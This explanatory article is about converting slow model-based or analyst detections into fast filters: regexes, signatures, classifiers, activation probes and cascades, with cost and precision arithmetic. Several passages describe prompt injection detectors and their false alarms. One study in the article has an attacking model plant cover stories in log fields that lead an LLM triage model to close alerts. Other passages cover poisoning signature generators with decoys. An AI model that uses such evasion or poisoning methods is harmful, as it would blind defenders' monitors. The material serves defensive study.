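# Turning Slow Model-Based Detections into Fast Filters, and What Is Lost

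## What slow detectors and fast filters are

A large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to read and write language, can judge whether an email, a file, a log entry or a request to a chatbot is harmful. It can take context into account and give a reason. But each judgment takes time and money, and mail providers, antivirus firms and AI companies handle far more items than they can afford to judge this way. So they use the model's findings to build cheaper checks that can run on all traffic before it passes. The model is a *slow detector*, a term that also covers a human analyst doing the same work by hand. The cheaper check is a *fast filter*, and building one from a slow detector's findings is called *conversion*.

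Suppose an employee receives an email with a link and the sentence "You must verify your mailbox within 24 hours or lose access." A model labels it phishing, an attempt to trick the reader into handing over a password or money. The stated reason is that the sender poses as the company's IT department while the link leads to a domain the company does not own. An engineer wants to stop further copies and writes a *regular expression* (regex), a compact notation for a set of strings that a program can search for in text:

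`verify your (mailbox|account) within [0-9]+ hours`

The bar separates alternatives and `[0-9]+` stands for one or more digits, so the pattern also catches "verify your account within 48 hours". The next day the attacker sends "Please confirm your mailbox by tomorrow evening" with the same link, and the email gets past the regex. The model would probably still catch it, because its verdict was based on the mismatch between the sender and the link, which the engineer left out of the regex.

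Models cope fairly well with this sort of rewording. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails in polished business language while keeping their meaning. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all caught the original emails. Of 189 rewritten emails, GPT-4o missed 8, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 and Grok-3 missed none.

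*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the email security company Sublime Security uses to do the engineer's job. The LLM-based system, called ADÉ, receives one malicious email, identifies what marks it as malicious, writes a rule, tests the rule on past mail and revises it until the results look acceptable. A reviewer then approves the rule. The company's researchers treat exact matches on a domain, an internet address or a hash as brittle, since an attacker can easily change any of these. Rules built from one email also tend to be narrow. On about 45,000 emails, ADÉ's rule caught fewer malicious messages than the human-written rule for the same attack in ten of eleven comparisons. For fake voicemail notices, ADÉ's rule caught 6 and the human-written rule caught 304. The comparison is uneven because the human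 authors drew on many examples of each attack and ADÉ had only one, though one flagged case may be all a defender has on the first day of a new attack.

### What makes a detector slow

Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, asked three LLMs to judge 1,500 emails and return a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason for each. An answer took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average, and 1,000 answers cost between 3 and 10 US cents. That is cheap for one mailbox, but a provider with a billion emails a day would pay roughly $32,000 to $102,000 daily. These prices are for judging only a few fields of each email, such as the sender and the subject line, without the message body.

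Checking every chatbot request with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Malware detection can also be slow, because a program must run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that records its behaviour, before a model can judge what it does. For some samples this takes five minutes or more, according to *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026).

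### The main kinds of fast filter

The narrowest is a *hash signature*. A hash function turns a file into a short string of fixed length, and two different files almost never give the same string, so the filter only has to compare each incoming file's hash with a list of known bad ones. According to *File hash signatures*, in the manual of the open-source antivirus program ClamAV, the match fails if even a single byte of the file changes. A hash would work badly on the mailbox email because each copy contains a different recipient's address.

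A *byte signature* is a stretch of bytes from inside a harmful file, and it matches any file that contains the same stretch. ClamAV stores these patterns in hexadecimal and, according to Cisco's documentation, allows wildcards in them. More generally, a *signature* is a fixed pattern, such as a hash or a byte string, whose presence marks an item as harmful. The distinction between signatures and regexes is loose, and *Command & Control* (Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja, 2014) uses a regex that matches the bytes of a malicious file as its example of a signature.

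A *behavioural rule* tests what an item does or how it relates to its surroundings, whereas a signature tests what it contains. For a program, the rule might search the sandbox record for a change to the computer's internet settings. For the mailbox email, it might require that the sender's name mention the IT department and that the link lead outside the company. The email rule would catch the reworded copy. Behavioural rules need more information than signatures, though, and gathering it takes time. Checking a sandbox record takes an instant, but someone has to run the program in the sandbox first to produce the record.

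Engineers train a *small classifier* on labelled examples instead of writing a pattern by hand. The classifier gives each new item a score, and the engineers choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. The classifier must use little enough compute to score every item. Small classifiers range from logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, to language models with one or two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) presents a small classifier for email, a neural network trained to imitate a larger model.

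An *activation probe* is a small classifier with an unusual input. While an LLM processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe reads those numbers. The deployed model has to compute them anyway in order to answer the user, so the only extra work is the probe's own. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe multiplies the activations x_j of each of the n tokens by a list of learned weights w and takes the average:

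score = (1/n) × (w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n)

The probe then adds a constant, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and flags the request if the number exceeds a threshold. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as an LLM judge. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a somewhat more elaborate probe, with about 350,000 parameters, to monitor a model with 501 billion. Probes read a model's activations, so they suit companies that run a model themselves but can't be used in a mail gateway that runs no LLM.

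Defenders can also combine the two kinds of detector in a *cascade*. The fast filter allows items with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends only the rest to the slow detector.

### What "deterministic" promises

Engineers often prefer a fixed filter because it is *deterministic*, meaning the same input always gives the same output. If the regex above flags an email once, it will flag that email every time, on every server. An engineer can also point to the words that triggered it.

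LLMs can be deterministic, but the way most people run them, they aren't, even with their randomness switched off. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers sent one large model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always picks its most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the word the model picks. Different wording doesn't necessarily change the verdict, but it could in a borderline case. When the researchers rewrote the computations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were the same,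 but the model ran more slowly.

A deterministic filter can also be wrong. If the company's real IT department writes "please verify your account within 24 hours", the regex blocks that email too, for every employee, until someone edits the pattern.

### How antivirus firms made signatures

Antivirus firms turned slow detections into fast filters long before LLMs, with human analysts as the slow detector. Kephart's 1990s IBM patent, *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, describes the process. An expert translated the virus from machine code into a readable form and discarded the parts likely to differ between copies. The expert then picked a remaining section that seemed unlikely to occur in legitimate programs and used the corresponding bytes as the signature.

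The patented method automates much of this. On an isolated machine, the operator lets the virus infect decoy programs, and software compares the resulting copies to find stretches of bytes that stay the same. The software takes every block of about 12 to 36 bytes from those stretches as a candidate, estimates how likely each is to appear in ordinary software, and keeps only those below a set probability. Kephart wanted an *invariant*, a feature that every working *variant* of an attack must keep. A variant is a changed version with the same harmful effect. Comparing copies can only approximate an invariant, because it finds bytes that have stayed the same so far, which a virus writer may be free to change later.

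*Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*, by Griffin, Schneider and colleagues, describes how the antivirus firm Symantec worked some fifteen years later. Customers and competitors sent in samples, analysts turned them into signatures, and the company delivered the updated signatures to hundreds of millions of users several dozen times a day. Most of the signatures were hashes, which typically matched one file each. In 2008 Symantec counted more than a million distinct malware samples, more than in all previous years combined, and the list of hashes grew with them.

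The researchers' answer was a system called Hancock, which looked for 48-byte sequences that many related malware files shared. To estimate how likely a sequence was to occur in harmless software, it multiplied together the probabilities of the individual bytes, each given the four bytes before it:

P(b_1 … b_48) = product over i of p(b_i | b_(i−4), b_(i−3), b_(i−2), b_(i−1))

The probabilities came from counts in a large *benign collection*, a set of items known to be harmless that is also used to test filters for false alarms. Symantec checked its signatures against several terabytes of harmless programs and required a false positive rate below 0.1%. The make-up of the collection matters greatly. Symantec acquired IBM's method in the mid-1990s and found that it raised many false alarms. Symantec's engineers believed this was because IBM's corporate customers used a fairly predictable range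 of software, which IBM could collect, while home users ran programs too varied for any collection to represent.

### How to measure a detector

Four quantities describe how well any detector does, slow or fast.

- *Recall*, or coverage, is the share of harmful items that it catches.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.
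- The *base rate* is the share of all traffic that is harmful. It belongs to the traffic, and the detector has no influence on it.

Precision follows from the other three. The harmful items that get flagged make up recall × base rate of all traffic, and the harmless items that get flagged make up false positive rate × (1 − base rate). Precision is the harmful part of all flags:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

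When Saul and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge sandbox records, it reached 96.2% recall with an 8.8% false positive rate. Half the files in their sample were malware, and at that base rate about 92% of the flags were right. If only one in 1,000 files were harmful, the same rates would give a very different result. In a million files, the model would catch 962 of the 1,000 harmful ones but also flag 87,912 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its 88,874 flags would be right.

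Better recall would hardly help, since precision would still be about 1.1% even if every harmful file were caught. Cutting the false positive rate to Symantec's ceiling of 0.1% would raise precision to 49%. A filter that catches only half of the harmful files but wrongly flags only one harmless file in 10,000 would reach 83%. For this reason, a filter can lose much of the model's recall in conversion and still be the one that a company trusts to block files.

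The effect appears even when harmful items are much more common than one in 1,000. Hasan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 179 emails, 9 of which were phishing. It caught 8 of the 9 but wrongly flagged 17 of the 170 harmless ones, so its precision was 32%. The recall figure is rough because there were so few phishing emails, but the test still shows how false alarms lower precision.

Recall is the hardest of these to measure on live traffic, because nobody has a list of the harmful items that got through. To estimate what the filter missed, the defender can send the slow detector an *audit sample*, a random sample of the items the filter let pass.

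### The steps of conversion

For the mailbox email, the work would run in this order:

1. Choose what to convert, and into what. A campaign that sends thousands of similar emails may justify a filter, while a one-off message to a single executive probably doesn't.
2. Prepare the cases. The engineer gathers the flagged emails, checks that the model's verdicts are right, and assembles a benign collection that includes genuine notices from the IT department.
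3. Build the filter, by writing a pattern or training a classifier. The mismatch between sender and link is a better basis than the phrase about 24 hours.
4. Test it. The engineer measures recall on flagged emails that played no part in building the filter, and the false positive rate on the benign collection.
5. Run it on live traffic, at first only recording what it would have blocked.
6. Update it. A fixed filter's recall falls as the traffic changes, which is *coverage decay*. Audit samples can reveal the fall, and the emails they turn up become cases for the next round.

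## Deciding which detections to convert, and into what

A defender who has both a slow detector and a fast filter can arrange them in three ways. The slow detector can judge every item, the filter can work alone, or the two can form a cascade. Let s be the cost of one slow check, f the cost of one fast check, and p the share of items that the filter passes on to the slow detector. The average cost per item is then:

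- slow detector on everything: s
- cascade: f + p·s
- filter alone: f

Suppose a mail provider handles 10 million emails a day, of which 10,000 are harmful. Checking an email costs $0.001 with the model and $0.000001 with the filter. Checking every email costs $10,000 a day with the model alone and $10 with the filter alone. In a cascade, the filter checks every email and sends some to the model. If it sends 2%, the cascade costs $210 a day, of which $200 goes to the model. The cascade also needs far less capacity. If each model call takes one second, the provider would have to keep about 116 calls running at any moment to check every email with the model, but only two or three for the cascade.

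To compare what each arrangement catches, suppose the model catches 95% of the harmful emails it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In the cascade, the filter doesn't block any emails itself, so the engineer can set it loosely, and the 2% of emails it passes on include 90% of the harmful ones. A filter working alone has no model to correct its mistakes, so the engineer sets it strictly, and it catches 60% of harmful emails while wrongly flagging one harmless email in 10,000.

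| Arrangement | Cost per day | Harmful emails caught | Harmless emails flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow detector on everything | $10,000 | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| Cascade | $210 | 8,550 | 1,910 | 82% |
| Filter alone | $10 | 6,000 | 999 | 86% |

The cascade raises far fewer false alarms than running the model on every email, because a harmless email now causes an alarm only if both stages wrongly flag it. The table probably understates the cascade's false alarms, because the model is likely to make more mistakes on harmless emails that the filter has also flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless emails it received, the cascade's precision would drop to 47%.

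The cascade's cost depends almost entirely on p, which can change suddenly. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a small classifier that chose which new programs to send to a sandbox. It sent 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar tools, but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools missing from its training data. If one new program in 1,000 were malicious, the sandbox would receive about 0.2% of all new programs in the first case and about 30% in the second. Sandbox capacity bought for the first case would be far too small for the second.

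### What a cascade can't recover

In the email example, the filter clears 1,000 of the 10,000 harmful emails. The model never reads them, so even a perfect model would catch only 9,000. When the filter only selects items for the model, the recall of the cascade is a product:

cascade recall = filter's recall × model's recall on the items it receives

Here that is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If the filter can also block items outright, the formula changes, but the harmful items it clears are still missed.

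OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a cascade of this kind for chatbot traffic. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a second model, which reasons about OpenAI's safety policy, decides whether to block the response. Together they reached 94.8% recall on OpenAI's biology test cases and 80.6% on its cybersecurity cases. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so recall on everyday harmful requests may differ. It published only the combined figures, so we can't tell how many of the missed cybersecurity cases reached the second model, and improving that model would help only with those.

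### Loose rules in front of a model

Some defenders reverse the usual order of conversion. They first write a deliberately loose rule, then have a model judge whatever the rule selects. The rule needs high recall but can raise many false alarms, so it is much easier to write.

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google uses this arrangement to find reverse shells. A reverse shell is a command that makes a victim's computer connect to the attacker's and hand over control of its command line. The loose rule, written in the pattern language YARA, selects commands that combine a few common strings, such as a network path (`/dev/tcp`) and the name of a shell (`sh`). It also matches harmless commands, including one that only tests whether a port is open.

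An engineer could prevent that false alarm by also requiring the string `>&`, which appears in a typical reverse shell but not in the port test. The tighter rule would miss reverse shells that redirect their input and output in another notation. Google avoids this problem by keeping the rule loose and having a classifier filter its matches. Of about 250 billion logged events a day, the rule selects 70,000 and the classifier keeps 5. After the system merges duplicates, analysts receive one reverse-shell ticket roughly every two days.

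Google's second stage is a small classifier based on short sequences of words. The team considered even language models with tens of millions of parameters too expensive for logs of this size. At the price in the email example, running a model on the raw log would cost $250 million a day, but running it on only the 70,000 selected commands would cost $70.

Momeni and colleagues tested their classifiers on a year of past investigation tickets. A reverse shell that the loose rule missed would be in that test only if something else had caught it. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about the second stage but little about the activity that the first stage doesn't select.

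Elastic, a company that sells search and security software, put an LLM in the second stage in June 2026. Its rule watches for `curl` and `wget`, two programs that attackers use to download tools but that ordinary cloud servers also run constantly. In the published version, the query drops downloads from a list of trusted hosts, drops any destination that five or more machines contacted, and sends at most 50 combinations of machine and destination to the model. In a seven-day test of the `wget` rule, three destinations reached the model. The model judged two harmless and one suspicious, but all three were false alarms.

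The test included no attacks, so it shows that the arrangement uses few resources but not that it detects attacks. Each filtering step could also filter out a real attack. The sample list of trusted hosts includes Google's cloud storage service, where attackers can host files, and Elastic advises customers to narrow that entry. An attacker who downloads the same tool onto five machines would also evade the model. Elastic keeps its older rules running alongside the new one, so they might still raise an alert.

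OpenAI's topic classifiers are also loose filters, because it is easier to recognise that a conversation is about biology than that it is dangerous. Even with such filters, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some launches, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

### Rules and models in a simulated company

Canale's study compares many of these options by running eleven families of detection methods on the same events. It simulates a company with 200 employees, 166 servers and 35 kinds of logs, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. The company produces about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with legitimate activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups that read as much data as a thief would.

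Because security analysts can investigate only a limited number of alerts, the study ranks each method's alerts by score and counts how many attacks the method finds before its false alarms exceed ten a day.

| Method | Attacks found at its own setting | False alarms per day | Attacks found within ten false alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Tuned rules | 60% | 62 | 52% |
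| Tuned graph fusion | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The tuned rules can check facts such as whether an employee is on call, and they have exceptions for harmless activity that triggered them during a trial period. Graph fusion adds up weak signals about people, devices and services that appear together in the logs. The signatures found the most attacks but produced too many alerts for anyone to work through.

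Checking one event against the signatures took only about a microsecond, however, while an LLM took 0.9 seconds (Gemini 3.1 flash-lite) or 6.1 seconds (Gemini 4) to judge one alert. In one cascade, 422,509 daily events produced 4,732 signals, and only 85 alerts went to the model. The earlier stages cost a hundredth of a cent a day, and the Gemini 4 calls cost 76 cents. At the same price per call, running Gemini 4 on every event would have cost about $3,800 a day, though single-event prompts would be shorter and somewhat cheaper.

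The models also closed many correct alerts. In a two-day run, the earlier stages found 39 of 73 attacks and passed all their alerts to an LLM, which could close any it classified as harmless. This cut false alarms from 33 a day to about 3. But flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks (44%), and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%), so analysts would have received no alerts for those attacks.

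Results were much better in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), where GPT-5 correctly identified 48 of 50 true alerts and all 50 false alarms from a public dataset. That test was small and half of its alerts were real, while Canale deliberately included legitimate activity that looked like an attack. The two studies also used different models. Defenders would need to measure this loss on their own alerts before letting a model overrule a rule.

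Canale reduced the loss by limiting which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only with a stated confidence of at least 90%. With graph fusion supplying the alerts, the full system found 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day over three simulated periods. Detection of 25 attacks depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and it missed none of them. In three new periods, it missed 4 of 23 such attacks.

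A false explanation can also mislead a model. Flash-lite closed 56% of the cases it had previously kept open when an attacking model could add text to fields such as a program's path and retry up to eight times. The successful text was usually a cover story, such as a claim that engineers had authorised the program for an urgent repair. A cover story would not affect a signature that matches the program's actions.

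The simulation favours the detectors in some ways, because every system keeps complete logs and a company of 200 people faces about 49 attacks a day, far more than in reality. The rules' recall also fell from 85% to 22% on attacks that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. On 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the methods only once detected the testers posing as attackers, even with 100 false alarms allowed per day. The study is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how many attacks any of them would catch.

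### When a finding is worth converting

Conversion works best when the evidence is in the item itself. In Canale's simulation, signatures recognised 90% of attacks by code running inside a service's container, an isolated environment for one program. For instance, loading a new module into the operating system from a temporary folder is suspicious on its own. Signatures found only 38% of attacks that misused services and machines. The evidence for those attacks was often an unusual amount of data or an unusual destination. Reading an entire database table could be theft or a backup, depending on which account does it and when.

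A fast filter can use some context if it stores the right history. Canale added a record of how much data each account normally read from each table at each hour, and the recommended system then found 29 of 39 data thefts it had previously missed. But this takes more work than writing a pattern, and the filter has to keep its records up to date. To catch harm that becomes visible only over several conversations, OpenAI runs separate checks across them.

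The detection also needs an invariant, or at least a feature that attackers would find hard to change. The outside link in the mailbox email is an example, because the attacker usually needs to bring the reader to a page the attacker controls. When the variants share a purpose but no particular string, as with reverse shells, a classifier is more suitable than a regex.

Volume matters because people have to write, test and maintain each filter. If the model already checks all the mail, a rule that handles 10,000 emails a day saves only $10 a day in model calls at the earlier price. The gain is much larger when the model can check only a sample, because the rule can catch copies the model would never have processed. Common harmless findings can be worth converting too. Elastic recommends putting the busiest, clearly safe download sites on the trusted list and leaving the rare ones to the model.

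Speed is a good reason to convert a detection only if the harm happens before the model can return a verdict. A mail server can hold a message for two seconds without anyone noticing, but a program may start encrypting files immediately. If a late verdict is still useful, the model can run in the background, as OpenAI's safety model sometimes does.

Finally, the choice depends on what happens when the filter is wrong. In Canale's test of automatic responses, the system isolated 16 accounts or machines a day, and two of these actions hit legitimate activity, such as an engineer fixing an outage. An email filter's mistakes are easier to tolerate because a quarantined message can be released later. Where a false block would be too harmful, the same pattern can still select items for a slow detector to check.

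These considerations suggest different filters for different findings:

| What the finding depends on | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| An identical file that keeps returning | Hash signature |
| Bytes or words that variants are likely to keep | Byte signature or regex |
| An action, or a mismatch between parts of the item | Behavioural rule |
| A meaning that attackers can express in many ways, with many labelled examples | Small classifier, or an activation probe if the defender runs the model |
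| Features that harmful and harmless items share | Loose rule followed by a slow detector |
| Rare events that make sense only in context | No conversion |

The choice between a classifier and a slow model can depend on how many examples are available. According to OpenAI, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which reason directly from a written policy. The company prefers reasoning models when examples are scarce, the distinctions are subtle or the policy is likely to change soon. A team may therefore use the slow model to detect a new type of attack at first, then switch to a classifier once it has collected enough examples.

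A defender should not convert the detection for misuse of emergency access into a fast filter. Many companies let engineers bypass the usual approvals during an outage, which is called "break-glass" access. In one of Canale's attacks, an employee uses it when there is no outage and then opens users' data. The employee wrote the justification in the log entry, so someone has to check other records to find out whether the emergency was real, such as who received an emergency call and what was failing at the time.

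A signature that matched every use of emergency access would mostly flag real emergencies, and blocking on it would lock engineers out during them. A trained model might not do much better. Canale trained a language model with four billion parameters on other types of attack, and it dismissed 25 of 56 alerts about misuse of emergency access after one pass through the training data and 10 after two. A rule can check whether anyone received an emergency call in the previous hour and alert an analyst if not. But the simulated company granted emergency access only about three times a day, so a person could review every case.

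## Preparing the flagged cases and the harmless ones

An engineer builds a fast filter from items that the slow detector flagged. When attacks are rare, most of these items can be harmless, and the features they share would then mostly be those of ordinary software. The engineer therefore first needs a collection of confirmed attacks, sorted into groups, and a collection of harmless items that shows what the filter has to let through.

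### Confirming the verdicts

A reviewer can roughly estimate the model's error rate from a random sample, without checking every verdict by hand, which would cancel the benefit of using a model. If the reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen flagged emails and finds no mistakes, the error rate among all flagged emails is probably below 3%.

That average can hide errors that cluster in one kind of item. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that labeling mistakes by the model Llama 3 70B reflected relationships between the categories. A model that judges email would probably confuse phishing with genuine security notices far more often than with newsletters. The reviewer should therefore check a few cases for each reason the model gives, including the rare ones.

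Other detectors' verdicts can also serve as evidence, but they are a poor substitute for checking. *AndroTruth* (2025), a dataset of Android malware labelled from experts' reports, includes families that more than 42 antivirus engines recognise even in the hardest cases, but some samples of another family, Gigabud, got no detections. Agreement among engines can also come from a single mistake. WeLiveSecurity's *kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) describes an experiment in which the antivirus firm Kaspersky made 20 harmless programs, created false detections for ten of them, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many engines. Ten days later, up to 14 other vendors were detecting files from those ten, though several flagged only one or two.

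Evidence about what an item does is more reliable. For the mailbox email, the reviewer can ask the IT department whether it sent the message and open the link in a sandbox to see whether the page has a password field.

### How a model's mistake becomes a rule

Suppose the company pays an outside firm to run its payroll. Each month 400 employees receive an email from "HR Payroll" with a link to the firm's website. The model usually recognises the firm, but it flags 20 of the 400 emails because the sender claims to be an internal department and the link leads outside the company. An engineer adds those 20 to the phishing cases and writes a rule that blocks any email with that mismatch. The model wrongly flagged 5% of the payroll emails, but the rule blocks all 400 because the engineer included the mismatch and left out the knowledge of the firm that usually kept the model from flagging them.

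Saul and colleagues found a real case of this kind. Gemini labelled a harmless program as malware partly because it changed the computer's proxy settings, which control how its internet traffic is routed. The program had a valid digital signature, and no engine on VirusTotal flagged it. The researchers asked Gemini to turn its reasoning into a rule, which flagged 158 (2.3%) of the 7,006 harmless files they ran it on.

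A small classifier can inherit mistakes in the same way. According to the mathematical analysis in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025), a large model and a small model trained on its single best answer both predict correctly when correct labels outnumber each kind of wrong label by a certain margin. If the small model learns from the large model's two most likely labels, the correct label only has to be more common than each wrong one. This helps only when there are more than two categories, since the two candidates would otherwise always be "harmful" and "harmless". Collecting more verdicts from the same model wouldn't help either, because they would repeat the same mistake.

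### Removing copies and grouping the rest

Attackers send the same thing many times, so a few campaigns can fill most of a collection. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) found that about 40% of the programs in two widely used Android malware datasets were duplicates, often the same malware with a new icon or background. When copies of one program fall into both the training and the test data, a classifier can score well by recognising programs it was trained on. Removing the duplicates lowered the score of every classifier in the study, by up to 18.5% in relative terms.

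Comparing hashes removes only exact copies. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) points out that variants of one family can still look alike after passing through the same packer, a tool that compresses a program and adds code to restore it when it runs. *MARS* (2026), a malware analysis system, instead computed a similarity score for pairs of files and grouped those that scored at least 70 out of 100. *APT-ClaritySet* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting two programs as duplicates if they do the same thing, even if their bytes differ. To test this method, the team made altered copies of programs and ran them in a sandbox to confirm that their behaviour matched. Two experts who reviewed the resulting groups agreed 96.8% of the time.

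Two mailbox emails that differ only in the recipient's address can count as one case. The engineer should keep the reworded copies, since they show what the attacker can change, and record how many copies arrived, since volume is one reason to build a filter.

The next step is to separate the attack families. Mailbox warnings and fake voicemail notices may share little more than a greeting and a link, so a pattern built from both would match much ordinary mail. Large families can also crowd out small ones, so *MARS* limited how many samples it collected from each.

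The model's stated reasons help with the grouping, and a reason that recurs across dozens of files is a better starting point for a filter than one that appears once. Saul and colleagues had Gemini examine 4,307 malware samples and write a rule for each behaviour that seemed to set a sample apart from harmless software. Of the 13,998 rules it wrote, 8,648 passed the researchers' checks, which included raising no false alarms on the 7,006 harmless files. Many of the surviving rules described the same behaviour, so the researchers grouped them by name into 704 clusters, the largest containing 155 rules. Another 1,692 rules resembled no other.

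A stated reason may not be what actually drove the verdict, but the engineer can test it by changing one feature at a time. If the model still calls the mailbox email phishing after the engineer replaces the outside link with the company's own address, the mismatch was not decisive. Changing "24 hours" to "this week" should make no difference. A finished entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
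|---|---|
| Verdict | Phishing |
| Stated reason | Sender poses as the IT department, but the link leads outside the company |
| Confirmation | IT did not send it, and the linked page asks for a password |
| Group | Mailbox warnings: 340 copies in 6 wordings |
| What varies | Wording, deadline, recipient |
| What stays | Mismatch between sender and link |

### What the benign collection must contain

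Random traffic contains too few of the harmless items that a filter is likely to get wrong. Suppose one email in 20,000 is a genuine notice about an expiring password. A random sample of 10,000 emails has a 61% chance of containing none. In that case, a rule that blocked every such notice would show no false alarms in testing, but it would block 500 genuine notices a day at a provider handling 10 million emails daily.

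The collection therefore needs harmless items that resemble attacks. For the mailbox filter, these would include real password notices, the payroll firm's emails, and messages in which employees forward a suspicious email to ask the security team whether it is safe. A forwarded message can contain the whole text of the attack.

A *prompt injection* is text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. According to *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), earlier work on a detector called PIGuard showed that a classifier trained only on attack text can learn to treat the vocabulary of attacks as a sign of malice and reject harmless prompts that use the same words. PIGuard's developers added harmless prompts containing those words to the training data.

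The same line of work produced NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts with one, two or three such trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the safety classifier Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, also raised more false alarms as the number of trigger words grew, though their false-alarm rates stayed below 4%. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms, but a detector that never flagged anything would get the same result, so results on look-alikes mean little without recall on real attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text can appear strong while blocking realistic harmless prompts.

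A model can write harmless look-alikes with little effort. *CAPTURE* (2025) used GPT-4o to help produce 510 harmless prompts with trigger words in six subject areas. But such prompts may be too easy. According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), NotInject's creators acknowledged that adding trigger words to prompts may understate the false alarms on realistic, varied ones. *PIDS-Bench* takes harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. Logs of past false alarms are another good source, since real users wrote those items and a real detector misclassified them.

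The collection also has to cover the different forms harmless cases take. *PromptShield* (2025) includes both ordinary conversations with chatbots and the more structured prompts that applications generate. For Windows programs, *MARS* includes signed commercial applications, unsigned open-source tools, installers, and legitimate software compressed with a packer. Without the last group, a filter could learn to treat all packed programs as malware.

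Random traffic is still necessary, because a set of look-alikes can't show how often the filter will raise false alarms in normal use. The two sets should stay separate so that each gives its own false-alarm rate.

Random traffic also contains attacks that nobody has noticed. If one email in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 includes about ten harmful ones. A good new rule might match one of them, and an engineer who demanded zero false alarms would throw the rule away. Someone should look at each match before counting it as a mistake.

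Rules that pass a careful test on harmless items can still raise false alarms later. Saul and colleagues kept only rules with no false alarms on their first month of data, but in later months the rules together flagged 1.6% of harmless files. Each rule adds a chance of a false alarm, and new harmless software keeps appearing.

### When attackers pollute the collection

Attackers write the items that get flagged, so they have some control over what a filter learns. Researchers studied this problem in the 2000s in detecting worms, which are programs that spread between computers over a network. Much of the work tested Polygraph, a 2005 system that generated signatures by comparing suspicious traffic with harmless traffic.

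Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), considered an attacker who sends harmless decoys along with the real attacks, so that both land in the suspicious collection. Polygraph's developers had reported that it could cope when 80% of that collection was ordinary harmless traffic, but decoys designed to mislead it caused serious trouble at 50%. In two sets of simulated attacks with one decoy per real attack, all three of Polygraph's signature types failed together in 44% of runs in one set and 20% in the other. Polygraph thus still produced a usable signature in most runs, but its Bayes signatures, which add up a score for each string, failed in at least 90% of runs. With two decoys per attack, all three types failed together in 62% and 85% of runs.

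Even a collection with no wrong labels can mislead. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) describes an attacker who controls only the content of the real attacks. The attacker adds irrelevant features, which the signature generator treats as essential, and then leaves them out of later attacks so that the signature misses those attacks. Someone running an email campaign could do this by putting an odd footer in all 340 early copies and then dropping it.

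The researchers simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers while Polygraph updated a signature that required every shared string. A worm without the irrelevant features infected about 5,000 computers, or 0.5%, before an accurate signature stopped it, while a worm with them infected 330,000, or 33%. The simulation assumed that each new signature reached every computer instantly, so a real defender might have done worse. Polygraph's Bayes signatures resisted this trick, but another that used features borrowed from harmless traffic could make them either block legitimate traffic or miss every attack.

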